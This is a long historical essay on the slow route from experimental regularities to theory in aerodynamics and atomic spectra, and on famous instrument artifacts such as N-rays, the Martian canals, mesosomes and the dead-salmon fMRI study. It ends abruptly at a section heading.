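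This problem is simple to state but very hard to solve, and early answers were absurd in opposite ways. Ludwig Hopf studied a fluid between two sliding plates and found that it never became unstable. Prandtl's student Oskar Tietjens found that a boundary layer was unstable even at very low Reynolds numbers. In 1929 another student, Walter Tollmien, used a more realistic speed profile and found that waves begin to grow at a Reynolds number of 420, based on the thickness of the layer, and only within a certain band of wavelengths. Hermann Schlichting then calculated how large these waves should become.

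Hardly anyone outside Göttingen believed the theory that boundary layers have an instability of their own. *A Kind of Boundary-Layer 'Flutter'* (Eckert 2017) describes the case against it, which was quite reasonable. In experiments, the layers stayed smooth well beyond Tollmien's limit, and the point where they broke up moved when the turbulence of the tunnel's air changed. This suggested that gusts in the air stream caused the breakdown, not an instability in the layer. Geoffrey Taylor told a congress in 1938 that "the experimental evidence is against the instability theory".

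At the US National Bureau of Standards, Galen Schubauer and Harold Skramstad studied the flow along a flat aluminium plate in an unusually quiet wind tunnel. They measured the air's speed with a hot wire, a very fine heated wire. Passing air cools the wire, so its electrical signal follows rapid changes in speed. Sometimes the signal was a regular sine wave.

They suspected that a vibrating probe or sound in the tunnel might be producing the signal, and they did a good deal of work to rule out such artifacts. The frequencies agreed with the theory, and so did the stranger finding that the speed near the wall rose when the speed further out fell. They then used a vibrating ribbon in the layer to make waves of a chosen frequency, and measured which ones grew and which died away as they travelled downstream. This was much stronger evidence than the natural waves, because the theory predicted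 the boundary between waves that grow and waves that die away. Hans Liepmann found the waves independently at the California Institute of Technology, and wartime secrecy kept both results out of the open literature until after 1945.

The histories disagree about whether anyone was looking for the waves. Eckert, who used letters and reports from the time, finds that the official purpose was to measure how slight turbulence affects the breakdown, and that the waves came as a surprise. Mease and Potzick, in *Air Flow and Turbulence in Boundary Layers*, write that Schubauer had been testing the theory on nights and weekends since the mid-1930s, while his superior, Hugh Dryden, doubted that his equipment was good enough. Both accounts could be partly true, since a proposal for funds need not mention a private project. But the experimenters called the oscillations unexpected in their paper, which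 is hard to reconcile with the claim that Schubauer had been looking for them for years.

The theory preceded Schubauer's experiment by more than ten years, and for much of that time measurements seemed to refute it. In a turbulent stream, gusts break up the boundary layer before weak waves have time to grow. Earlier experimenters described their own tunnels accurately, but they wrongly concluded that the instability did not exist. According to Mease and Potzick, the fluctuations had to be below about 0.1 percent of the stream's speed for the waves to appear. *An Experimental Study of Boundary-Layer Transition* (1957) later found that the waves still play an important part at 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

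### Correcting for the tunnel

Unlike an aircraft, a model in a tunnel also has walls around it and struts holding it up. Experimenters can remove some of the resulting errors with the right procedure. For instance, if the stream is not quite horizontal, the balance measures a little of the lift as drag. Jacobs and Abbott describe testing the wing upright and then upside down to reveal the tilt. Langley measured the force on the struts by enclosing their ends in a hollow dummy wing that did not touch the balance, so the balance registered only the force on the struts.

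This left out how the struts disturb the air around the model, an effect Langley at first usually ignored. Langley later reissued its data with a correction, in Jacobs, *Airfoil Section Data Obtained in the N. A. C. A. Variable-Density Tunnel*.

The effect of the walls requires theory. A wing gets its lift by pushing air downwards, and the air behind its tips rolls up into two trailing vortices. Walls limit the downward motion, so the model has less drag for its lift than it would in open air. Theorists calculate the difference by imagining further vortices outside the tunnel, placed so that no air crosses the walls, and working out the upward flow that these would cause at the wing. For a round tunnel of diameter D and a wing with lift coefficient C_L, Jacobs and Abbott add to the measured drag coefficient

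C_L²S/(2πD²).

Langley's standard wing had an area of 150 square inches and the tunnel was 60 inches across, so at a lift coefficient of 0.7 the correction is 0.0032. The next correction was much larger. Designers wanted the drag of the wing's cross-section alone, so that they could apply it to wings of any span, and this meant subtracting the drag due to the trailing vortices. For a common section called the Clark Y, Jacobs and Abbott give a drag coefficient of 0.0112. On the same formulas, the figure before these corrections must have been about 0.035, so the corrections removed roughly two thirds of the measured drag.

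The formulas came from Prandtl, Munk and the British aerodynamicist Hermann Glauert. Eckert traces Prandtl's wing theory to wartime measurements of hundreds of wing sections in the Göttingen tunnels, so tunnel data helped produce the theory that engineers then used to correct tunnel data. Creţu considers this kind of mutual support difficult, but it is fairly harmless here because engineers can test the same section on wings of different spans, or in tunnels of different widths, and check whether the corrections remove the expected differences between the raw readings.

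Nobody found an equally good formula for turbulence. Munk had argued in 1921 that turbulence would cause only small errors as long as there was little of it. But his tunnel turned out to be very turbulent, as von Doenhoff and Abbott acknowledge in *The Langley Two-Dimensional Low-Turbulence Pressure Tunnel*. Langley's tests in the variable-density tunnel and the much larger Full-Scale Tunnel gave considerably different results at the same Reynolds number.

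Eastman Jacobs persuaded the NACA to build a tunnel with less turbulent airflow. One way to reduce turbulence is to pass the air through a fine grid and then a narrowing passage. If the air's speed rises tenfold while the fluctuations stay the same size, they become a tenth as large relative to that speed. The NACA officially called the tunnel an icing tunnel, because boundary layer research sounded too academic to justify the cost.

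In the new tunnel, wings shaped to keep the boundary layer smooth had between a third and half the drag of ordinary wings. The P-51 Mustang fighter used such a wing, but Eckert thinks the flow over it in service was probably less smooth than the NACA claimed.

### What carries over to full size

The safest results to carry from a model to an aircraft are those that change little with Reynolds number. Georg Fuhrmann, one of Prandtl's assistants, compared the pressures on six airship models with calculations for a frictionless fluid. They agreed closely at the front, where friction matters only in a thin layer, but differed towards the stern, where the flow can separate. Lift at small angles usually carries over well because friction has little effect on it too. Drag and the angle at which a wing stalls are riskier to carry over, since both depend on where the boundary layer turns turbulent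 and where it leaves the surface.

If the flow changes character somewhere between the model's Reynolds number and the aircraft's, extrapolation fails however good the measurements are. Göttingen's figures for the sphere were accurate, and anyone who had extended them to a faster sphere would have overestimated its drag by a factor of about two. (Researchers who study small neural networks as models of large ones face a similar risk.)

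Matching the Reynolds number is not always enough. Near the speed of sound, the Mach number (the speed divided by the speed of sound) must match as well. Pressurizing the tunnel helps because it raises the air's density, and so the Reynolds number, without changing the speed of sound much. Ladson (1988), in *Effects of Independent Variation of Mach and Reynolds Numbers*, used Langley's low-turbulence tunnel to vary the two separately, with Mach numbers from 0.05 to 0.36 and Reynolds numbers from about 2 to 12 million. Cooling the gas helps further, and NASA's National Transonic Facility uses very cold nitrogen to reach the Reynolds numbers of large airliners. A model must also bend as the original does. Small propellers don't bend like full-size ones, which is partly why Langley built a tunnel for full-size propellers in the 1920s.

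Engineers can avoid the problem of scale by testing a full-size aircraft. *The World's Largest Wind Tunnels* (Mort, 2021) describes two NASA tunnels in California, the larger 80 feet high and 120 feet wide. But even a full-size aircraft meets different turbulence in a tunnel than it does in the open air. Engineers cannot reliably calculate how much that difference matters, because Tollmien and Schlichting's waves are only the first stage in the breakdown of smooth flow, and there is still no satisfactory theory of the later stages.

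## Spectral lines and the wait for quantum theory

The Wright brothers could use their tables to find how much lift a wing would give, but not to explain why. Spectroscopy produced a far more exact regularity that was also unexplained. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for the wavelengths of light from glowing hydrogen. It was accurate to about one part in 40,000, but nobody explained it correctly until 1913. By contrast, when new measurements of the radiation from a hot oven were made in 1900, the German physicist Max Planck found a formula within days and derived it within ten weeks.

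### What a spectroscope records

A spectroscope sorts light by wavelength. Light enters through a narrow slit. A prism or ruled grating then bends each wavelength by a different amount, and a lens forms an image of the slit for each one. If the light contains only certain wavelengths, the observer sees separate bright lines, and the position of each line gives its wavelength.

In 1814 the German optician Joseph Fraunhofer found hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. One dark pair, which he called D, lay exactly where lamp flames give a bright yellow pair. The meaning of this match stayed unclear for over forty years, partly because the yellow pair appeared in almost every flame. The pair comes from sodium, and Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen later found that less than a millionth of a milligram is enough to make it visible, so a trace of salt could contaminate nearly any sample.

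In 1859 Kirchhoff sent bright sunlight through a flame containing sodium. The dark D lines in the sun's spectrum became darker, even though the flame emits yellow light at the same wavelengths. Sodium vapour evidently absorbs the wavelengths it emits, so the sun's atmosphere must contain sodium. Using purified salts, he and Bunsen showed that each metal gives its own set of lines, whatever compound it is in. They then discovered caesium when the residue of a mineral water gave blue lines that matched no known element. Kirchhoff and Bunsen could identify elements this way without a theory of why each one emits the lines it does.

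A chemist can identify an element just by matching its lines, but finding a law behind the lines required accurate wavelengths. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström supplied them in 1868, including those of the four visible lines of hydrogen: 656.210, 486.074, 434.01 and 410.12 nanometres.

### Atoms as bells

Most physicists supposed that atoms vibrate and give out light much as a bell gives out sound. If so, the frequencies of the lines might be whole-number multiples, or harmonics, of one low frequency. In 1871 the Irish physicist George Johnston Stoney reported that three of hydrogen's four lines fitted this idea, as the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a vibration with a wavelength of about 0.0131277 millimetres. Dividing by those numbers gives 656.39, 486.21 and 410.24 nanometres, which agree very well with Ångström's measurements after correcting for air, which shortens the waves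 by about 0.03 percent. The fourth line, at 434 nanometres, did not fit because it would have to be harmonic number 30.24.

Arthur Schuster, a physicist in Manchester, asked how many such matches chance would produce. He compared the number of simple ratios in real spectra with the number expected from randomly placed lines, and in 1881 he reported no convincing excess. He suspected that some unknown law might happen to give harmonic ratios in special cases. According to Chemistry World, he told the British Association the following year that even predicting the notes of a known vibrating system is often too hard, and that working out the shape of a bell from its notes would be harder still.

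### Balmer's formula

Balmer did not try to work out the shape of the bell. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, describes looking for a common factor in Ångström's four wavelengths. He found that they were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 times 364.56 nanometres. If one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32, the numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. So

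λ = 364.56 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres.

The first three lines come out as follows:

n = 3: 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.2

n = 4: 364.56 × 16/12 = 486.1

n = 5: 364.56 × 25/21 = 434.0.

For n = 7 the formula gives a line at 397.0 nanometres. Balmer knew of no such line and thought the formula might not hold generally. But his colleague Eduard Hagenbach told him that others had already measured the line, along with several more in the ultraviolet light of white stars, and the formula fitted those too.

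The formula also accounts for Stoney's harmonics. It makes 1/λ proportional to 1/4 − 1/n², which equals 20/144, 27/144 and 32/144 for n = 3, 4 and 6, but 30.24/144 for n = 5. Stoney had found a real pattern in accurate data, but the slow vibration he inferred from it does not exist.

Balmer made a similar mistake when he tried to extend his own formula. He guessed that hydrogen might have further series, with 9 or 16 in place of 4 and the same factor of 364.56. The series with 9 would begin at 833 nanometres, but the real one begins at 1,875. He couldn't tell from one series of lines, however exact, which parts of the formula would change in the next.

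### Rydberg and Ritz

The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg found the better generalisation by working with 1/λ, the number of waves per centimetre, instead of the wavelength itself:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²).

Balmer's series has n₁ = 2, and his factor makes R about 109,700 per centimetre. Rydberg found that similar formulas fitted sodium, potassium and other elements if he added a small correction to each whole number. R was practically the same for all of them. This was perhaps the best clue that the formula reflected something all atoms share, since these elements otherwise have little in common with hydrogen.

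In Rydberg's form, each line is the difference between two terms. Ritz (1908), a Swiss theorist, used this to predict new lines from old ones, and called the rule the combination principle. Ångström's first two hydrogen lines have 15,239 and 20,573 waves per centimetre. Both contain the term 1/2², which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a line with 1/3² − 1/4². The difference is 5,334 waves per centimetre, which is a wavelength of 1.875 micrometres, in the infrared. Friedrich Paschen wrote to Ritz that he had observed this line.

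Norton (2021), in *Mutually Supporting Evidence in Atomic Spectra*, asks what justified trusting the principle in 1908. He finds it plausible that such a simple formula was unlikely to fit so well by accident, but notes that this argument relies on some deeper regularity that nobody could then identify.

### Why the formula explained so little

Hydrogen's lines form an odd pattern for a vibrating object. A string's overtones rise in frequency without limit, but Balmer's lines crowd together towards a limit at a wavelength of 364.56 nanometres. In 1897 Lord Rayleigh pointed out another difficulty, which was that the spectral formula is simple in the frequency itself, while the mechanics of vibration usually gives a simple expression for the square of the frequency. For a weight on a spring, for example, the square is proportional to the stiffness divided by the mass.

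Ritz found a way round this. A charge in a magnetic field circles at a frequency proportional to the field, without any squaring. The field of a magnetic pole weakens as the square of the distance, so the field on a charge in line with a bar magnet is the difference between two inverse squares, one for each pole. Ritz imagined atoms containing rows of tiny identical magnets, which made the distances whole-number multiples of one length, and he recovered Balmer's formula. He had derived it five years before Bohr, but there was no independent evidence for the magnets, and atoms do not contain them.

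Physicists also lacked two of the facts they needed. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897, but his later model of the atom spread the positive charge through a sphere. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford inferred from the scattering of alpha particles that the positive charge sits in a tiny nucleus. Rutherford's atom was unstable by the physics of the time. Baily (2012) explains in *Early Atomic Models* that a circling electron should lose energy as light and spiral inwards, and that its frequency would change continuously as it did so, giving a continuous band of colour instead of lines.

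The nuclear atom also had nothing to fix its size. Thomson's sphere had a set radius, but Bohr (1913) observed in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* that no combination of the charges and masses of an electron and a nucleus gives a length. Including Planck's constant h, which came from his work on heat radiation, makes one possible. The quantity h²/(4π²me²), where m and e are the electron's mass and charge, is a length of about half an ångström, roughly the radius of a hydrogen atom. Nobody could have calculated the Rydberg constant R from more basic quantities before 1900, because h was unknown.

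### Bohr's calculation

Niels Bohr, a young Danish physicist who had worked with Rutherford, was trying to explain how the nuclear atom could be stable. At the end of January 1913 he told Rutherford that he was not dealing with spectral lines. Soon afterwards a colleague, Hans Hansen, asked him how his theory accounted for them and pointed him to Balmer's formula. On 6 March Bohr sent Rutherford a draft that explained the formula.

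Suppose an electron circles a hydrogen nucleus f times a second, and let W be the energy needed to remove it completely. Ordinary mechanics gives

f = (√2/π) W^(3/2)/(e²√m),

which allows an orbit for every value of W. Bohr kept only those orbits for which

W = nhf/2,

where n is a whole number. His reason was that the electron starts far away, revolving zero times a second, and ends up revolving f times, so he supposed that it emits n portions of light at the average frequency, f/2. This was a shaky argument, and he said in the paper that one could reach the same result from different assumptions. Eliminating f leaves

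W = 2π²me⁴/(n²h²).

He then assumed that an electron gives out no light while it stays in one of these orbits. When it drops from one to another, the energy it loses leaves as light of a single frequency ν, equal to that energy divided by h:

ν = (2π²me⁴/h³)(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²).

This is Rydberg's formula in terms of frequency, and the factor in front is R times the speed of light. With the values of e, m and h available to him, Bohr calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second for this factor, compared with an observed value of 3.290 × 10¹⁵. He attributed the 6 percent difference to errors in the constants. This was reasonable because he obtained m from e and the measured ratio e/m, so his result depends on the fifth power of e, and a 1 percent error in e changes it by 5 percent.

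The theory went beyond the formula. It implied a series with n₁ = 1 in the far ultraviolet, which Theodore Lyman reported in 1914. It also suggested why experimenters had seen only 12 of Balmer's lines in glass tubes while astronomers had seen 33 in the stars. The width of an orbit grows as n². By n = 33 it is about 120 nanometres, which is the distance between molecules in a gas at 0.02 millimetres of mercury, so atoms this large need very thin gas. Gas that thin gives enough light to see only in an enormous volume.

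Still, there was reason for caution, because J. W. Nicholson, an English mathematician, had recently matched the ratios of several wavelengths from the sun's corona with great accuracy. Like Bohr, he used a nuclear atom and Planck's constant, but his atoms belonged to hypothetical elements. Bohr thought the agreement strongly supported the foundations of Nicholson's calculations, though he objected that an atom whose frequency depends on its energy could not emit a steady wavelength. The lines eventually turned out to come from iron and other ordinary metals that had lost many electrons.

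### The helium test

On 29 October 1896 Williamina Fleming, who examined photographic plates at the Harvard College Observatory, measured six unfamiliar lines in the light of the star ζ Puppis. McEachern and Friedrich (2024), in *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model*, found the entry in her logbook. The observatory's director, Edward Pickering, credited her with finding the star's peculiar spectrum, but the lines now bear his name. He attributed them to an element not yet found on earth and fitted them with

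λ = 465.0 × m²/(m² − 4) − 103.2 nanometres.

For m = 5 to 10, this formula reproduces all six of Fleming's wavelengths to within about half a nanometre. But she had placed the faintest line at 450.5 nanometres, when it lies near 454. The formula fitted this wrong value as well as the correct ones, which is a risk when a formula has two adjustable numbers and only six lines to match.

In 1897 Pickering found a better formula, which amounts to

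λ = 364.6 × n²/(n² − 16).

Even values of n give Balmer's lines and odd values give the new ones, so he now assigned both to hydrogen. In 1912 the English spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced the new lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. Hydrogen alone did not produce them, but nobody had seen them in pure helium either.

Bohr assigned them to helium. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, and if only one electron circles it, the factor e⁴ becomes 4e⁴. The series then follows

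1/λ = 4R(1/4² − 1/n²),

which is Pickering's second formula rearranged. The pattern of wavelengths was the same whether the light came from hydrogen obeying an unusual rule or from ionized helium, meaning helium that has lost an electron. In Rutherford's laboratory, Evan Evans settled much of the matter by obtaining the strongest of the disputed lines from helium with no sign of hydrogen.

Fowler then raised a sharper objection. When he compared precise measurements of the two series, the constant for the disputed lines was 4.0016 times hydrogen's, and Bohr's theory required exactly 4. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as if it were too heavy to move. In fact the electron and nucleus both circle their common centre of mass, so m should be mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. In modern figures a hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus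 about 7,294 times. The ratio becomes

4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163.

Fowler accepted this. Bohr could not adjust the correction to fit the measurement, because chemists and physicists had already measured the masses it uses. The electron's charge and Planck's constant cancel out of the ratio, so uncertainty in their values did not affect it. The simple hydrogen formula predicts a ratio of exactly 4, so the measurement that had seemed to refute Bohr counted against his rivals instead.

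Fowler's accuracy was essential. AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model* calculates that Pickering's 1897 wavelengths would have given 4.00101 or 4.00011, depending on the column of his table. When Albert Einstein heard of the result at a conference in 1913, he said "the theory of Bohr must then be right".

### Heat radiation in Berlin

Kirchhoff had shown that the radiation inside a closed oven depends only on its temperature, not on the material of its walls. Physicists at the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, the German standards laboratory in Berlin, measured this radiation through a small hole in a heated cavity. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed that the energy at frequency ν and absolute temperature T is proportional to ν³e^(−cν/T), where c is a constant. This formula fit the measurements well at short wavelengths, and Planck believed he could derive it from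 thermodynamics.

In 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured much longer wavelengths. They isolated these wavelengths by reflecting the radiation several times off crystals such as rock salt, which strongly reflect only a narrow band of the infrared. *The invention of the quantum energy concept according to Planck* gives their range as 30 to 60 micrometres, at 200 to 1,500 degrees Celsius. At a fixed wavelength in this range, the energy kept rising in proportion to the temperature, whereas Wien's formula predicts that it levels off.

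The range of wavelengths mattered a great deal, because more precise measurements of visible light would hardly have helped reveal the error in Wien's formula. According to the law Planck later found, Wien's formula at 1,500 kelvin is wrong by only about one part in ten million for orange light, but at 50 micrometres it gives less than a fifth of the true energy.

Rubens and his wife visited the Plancks on 7 October 1900, and Rubens described the new results. According to *The invention of the quantum energy concept*, Planck found his formula that day and sent Rubens a postcard that night, but *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) describes him withdrawing for several days. Planck presented the formula publicly on 19 October.

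He could work this quickly because he already had most of an argument. If E is the average energy of an oscillator in the oven's walls and S is its entropy, thermodynamics requires dS/dE = 1/T. Wien's formula makes d²S/dE² proportional to −1/E. Rubens's finding that E is proportional to T makes it proportional to −1/E². *I didn't reflect much on what I was doing* explains that Planck replaced Wien's expression with one of the form

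d²S/dE² = −a/[E(E + b)],

which behaves like −1/E when E is small and like −1/E² when E is large. Integrating once gives 1/T, and solving for E gives

E = b/(e^(b/aT) − 1).

In modern notation b is hν and a is Boltzmann's constant, k. *Blackbody Radiation in Classical Physics* (2017) fairly calls this step an interpolation, since Planck chose a simple expression that joined two known limits. The Berlin experimenters soon found that the resulting formula fitted all their measurements, as *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) recounts. On 14 December Planck derived the formula by assuming that the oscillators exchange energy only in portions of size hν.

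### What made the difference

Planck already had a theory of cavity radiation, with one doubtful step, when Rubens brought him new measurements. The measurements contradicted that step and supplied the limit that its replacement had to satisfy. Because the radiation doesn't depend on what the cavity walls are made of, Planck could model them as imaginary oscillators without knowing anything about real atoms. Balmer's spectral lines did depend on the inside of the atom, and in 1885 no theory of the atom was close enough to the truth for physicists to correct it using the lines.

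More hydrogen lines, or more accurate ones, would probably not have shortened the wait by much. The missing facts came from other apparatus, with h coming from the Berlin ovens and the nucleus from Rutherford's scattering experiments. Once both were available, Balmer's formula led to a theory within two years, and within weeks of Bohr's looking at it. (Neural scaling laws, which predict how a network's error falls as the network grows, may be waiting for facts of this kind.)

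Bohr began developing his model of the atom without using spectral lines, but they then shaped the model. Norton shows that if atoms emit light by dropping from one fixed energy to another, those energies can be read from Rydberg's formula, and they form a discrete set. Later quantum theory also corrected Ritz's principle, a regularity that had supported it. The principle predicts some lines that atoms do not ordinarily emit, and quantum theory gives rules for which ones are missing.

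The contrast in speed is smaller if an explanation must include the reason energy comes in discrete amounts. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* finds little sign that Planck's law had any immediate impact, and Bohr's rules of 1913 contradicted the electrodynamics of the time without replacing it. Wolfgang Pauli and Erwin Schrödinger each derived the hydrogen spectrum from quantum mechanics in 1926, 41 years after Balmer published his formula.

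## Instrument artifacts mistaken for discoveries

Hydrogen's spectral lines were a real effect that went unexplained for decades. In the same period, people also built theories on instrument records of things that did not exist. A sticking pencil in a steam engine indicator only distorted the record of a real pressure. In the worst cases, the observer, the preparation of the specimen or the data analysis produced the entire effect.

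### N-rays

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, reported a new kind of radiation and named it N-rays after the city. He detected it by eye. A small electric spark or a phosphorescent screen seemed to brighten slightly when N-rays fell on it. According to APS's *September 1904*, hundreds of papers followed, 26 of them by Blondlot. Researchers reported that N-rays passed through wood and metal but not water, that a brick could store them, and that the human brain gave them off.

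Many other physicists saw nothing, including Heinrich Rubens, whose heat measurements had led Planck to his radiation law. Believers in the rays replied that their critics' eyes were not sensitive enough. In 1904 Robert Wood of Johns Hopkins University, who had also failed to find the rays, went to Nancy to watch. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints the letter that Wood then sent to *Nature*.

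Wood asked the experimenters to watch the screen and say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They were wrong every time, and reported changes in brightness while his hand was still. They also believed that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and they located its bright places by moving a thin phosphorescent line along it. When Wood removed the prism in the dark, they still reported the bright places in the same positions. He also asked them to tell from the screen which way round he had placed the prism, and they were wrong in all three trials. Guessing would give this result one time in eight, so it is weak evidence by itself. The observer reported that a steel file, supposedly a source of N-rays, made a dim clock face easier to see, and reported the same effect when Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood.

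The spectrum was also optically implausible. The observers found bright and dark places less than 0.1 millimetres apart, but a beam about 3 millimetres wide should have blurred such fine detail.

Blondlot also had photographs of the spark, which looked like objective proof. But the spark's brightness varied by about 25 percent, and the experimenter made the two images, with and without N-rays, by shifting the plate holder by hand every five seconds. He knew which image was which and could have exposed one slightly longer without noticing. Wood proposed a blind test. Since water was supposed to stop N-rays, someone would photograph the spark through sealed screens without knowing which held wet paper and which held dry. Within months of Wood's letter, hardly anyone believed in the rays, though Blondlot went on studying them for years.

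### The canals of Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew a network of fine, straight lines on Mars. The American astronomer Percival Lowell later took them for canals built by Martians. At first only Schiaparelli saw the lines, but then other observers did too. A reviewer in the Edinburgh Review noted that different people, working independently from the drawings of Lowell's group, had produced much the same map. The reviewer found it almost impossible to believe that the map was wrong.

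Evans and Maunder, in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars* (1903), tested whether people could see canal-like lines where there were none. They asked Greenwich schoolboys, mostly aged 12 to 14 and unaware of the controversy, to copy a picture of Mars from seats 15 to 62 feet away. One picture had six black dots and no lines. Five of the six boys sitting about 35 feet away joined some of the dots with fine straight lines.

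Another picture had small winding marks and scattered specks. The boys drew an average of 2 canals each at 15 feet, 5 at about 25 feet and 1.3 at about 37 feet. Only three boys sat at about 25 feet, but the pattern makes sense. The nearest boys could see the marks as they were, and the furthest could hardly see them at all. At the middle distance, the details were too small to see separately, and the eye merged them into lines.

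The boys agreed more closely about the canals than about the main features of the picture, and those who drew best generally drew the most canals. Three of them drew the same canal where Schiaparelli's maps had none. Independent observers can therefore agree on an artifact because their eyes are similar.

This showed only that the canals could be an illusion. Evans and Maunder also drew real lines on a picture, and ten of eleven boys copied them without hesitation. People can see a line much narrower than the smallest dot they can see. Evans and Maunder argued that if Mars had the lines on the maps, every observer would have seen them and there would have been no controversy. This is a good argument against canals as sharp as the ones on the maps, but not against fainter ones.

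Better telescopes supported those who doubted the Martian canals. Eugène Antoniadi had once accepted the canals, but when he looked at Mars through the 33-inch telescope at Meudon, near Paris, on 20 September 1909, he saw a great deal of detail and no canals (Ashworth, *Scientist of the Day*).

The idea of Martian canals survived partly because a second instrument, the camera, seemed to confirm it. *First photographs of the canals of Mars* (1906) offered the plates as objective proof. According to Achieving the Dream's *A Martian Controversy*, Earl Slipher of Lowell's observatory still cited photographs as proof in 1962. But the photographs were taken through the same kind of telescope and the same unsteady air, and people still had to pick out faint marks by eye. The spacecraft Mariner 4 found no canals in 1965, though its 21 pictures covered only about 1 percent of the planet, according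 to figures in NASA's *Triumph of Mariner 4*. The canals disappeared from maps after further Mariner flights.

### Mesosomes

Wood and Antoniadi could test the observer by changing what he was looking at or how well he saw it, but with bacteria the problem arose earlier, when the specimen was prepared. Dubochet (1987), in *Life, Liquids and Cryo-Electron Microscopy*, explains that liquid water evaporates in the vacuum inside an electron microscope, so for about fifty years biologists removed all the water from their specimens. To preserve a bacterium's structure, they first fixed it, usually with osmium tetroxide, a chemical that hardens the contents of the cell. Then they dried it, embedded it and cut it into very thin slices.

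From 1953, the slices of some bacteria showed folded membranes inside the cell, apparently an unexpected structure that the instrument had revealed. In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, Nanninga (2023) recalls how researchers interpreted them. Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga worked, thought they might do the job that mitochondria do in larger cells. Because mesosomes often touched the cell's DNA, others theorized that a mesosome anchors the DNA to the cell membrane and splits in two when the cell divides, separating the two copies.

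Around 1967 Nanninga began to study *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracturing. He froze living cells, broke them open in a vacuum, coated the broken surface with metal and looked at the metal copy. At first he did not doubt that mesosomes existed. *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (Nanninga, 1968) still describes their close association with the DNA, visible in some cells he had fixed with osmium before freezing. He eventually concluded that mesosomes appeared only in cells that had been fixed first. When he presented this at conferences, people reacted with disbelief and sometimes hostility.

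Nanninga freeze-fractured both fixed and unfixed bacteria and found mesosomes only in the fixed cells. Their absence from the unfixed cells alone would not have been enough to show that they were artifacts, because a structure can be present in frozen cells but hard to see, as bacterial DNA is. But freeze-fracturing had revealed mesosomes in the fixed cells, so the method could detect them, and fixation was the obvious difference between the groups.

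*Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), by Jacques Dubochet and colleagues, confirmed the result with thin slices of frozen cells that still contained their water. The team found that mesosomes appear in large numbers during osmium fixation. Cutting severely damaged the slices, but the damage always followed the direction of the knife, so the team could recognise it and allow for it.

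An artifact can still be informative. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports many mesosome-like structures in *B. subtilis* cells treated with a toxin and few in untreated cells. Living cells do not contain these structures. Fixation probably produces them more readily when the membrane is already damaged, so their number may indicate membrane damage.

Some bacteria may have real membrane folds of this kind. Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, found folds in about 35 percent of the cells they examined, which they had frozen without chemical fixation. Results were consistent across three cultures of each of two strains, but all the cultures went through the same steps, including suspension in salt solution, so the authors' results cannot rule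 out an effect of those steps. Similar folds in other frozen species are better evidence. These findings do not show that the mesosomes reported in *B. subtilis* were real.

### The dead salmon

A brain scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each. Researchers commonly test every voxel to see whether its signal changes during a task. If they call a change significant when chance would produce one as large only once in a thousand tests, then 10,000 tests on pure noise yield on average

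10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false positives.

If 10,000 independent tests each have a 0.001 chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 percent. A full scan can have 130,000 voxels, which at the same rate gives about 130 false positives on average.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, used a dead fish to show that an artifact can look like a discovery. They put the salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the significance threshold of 0.001, including a cluster in the brain cavity. Because the salmon was a null model, a system known to lack the effect sought, any brain activity the analysis found had to be an artifact.

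Chance alone would give about 8 false positives, not 16. If the voxels were independent, 16 or more would turn up less than 1 percent of the time, but the software had smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels rise and fall together. False positives then tend to come in clusters, so requiring several active voxels side by side, a common precaution at the time, offers uncertain protection.

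The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The simplest way to set one is to divide the acceptable chance of any false positive by the number of tests. For a 5 percent chance over 10,000 tests, each test needs a threshold of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. This is too strict when neighbouring voxels are related, and it can hide real effects. Bennett and his colleagues used two less strict corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive while allowing for the smoothing, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. With either correction, no voxels in the salmon showed up as active, even at relaxed thresholds.

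Software for these corrections was already standard, but many researchers didn't use it. In 2008, by the count in the full paper by Bennett and colleagues, 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* corrected for multiple tests, as did 9 of 42 presentations at one conference session. The salmon does not show how many of the uncorrected results were false. (Researchers who interpret neural networks face a similar problem when they search thousands of internal quantities for a pattern.)

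In the 1960s, particle physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps on graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), they first accepted a bump that chance would produce in 0.27 percent of cases. They lowered the threshold to 0.0064 percent after someone pointed out how many graphs they plotted each year.

### When agreement between methods is evidence

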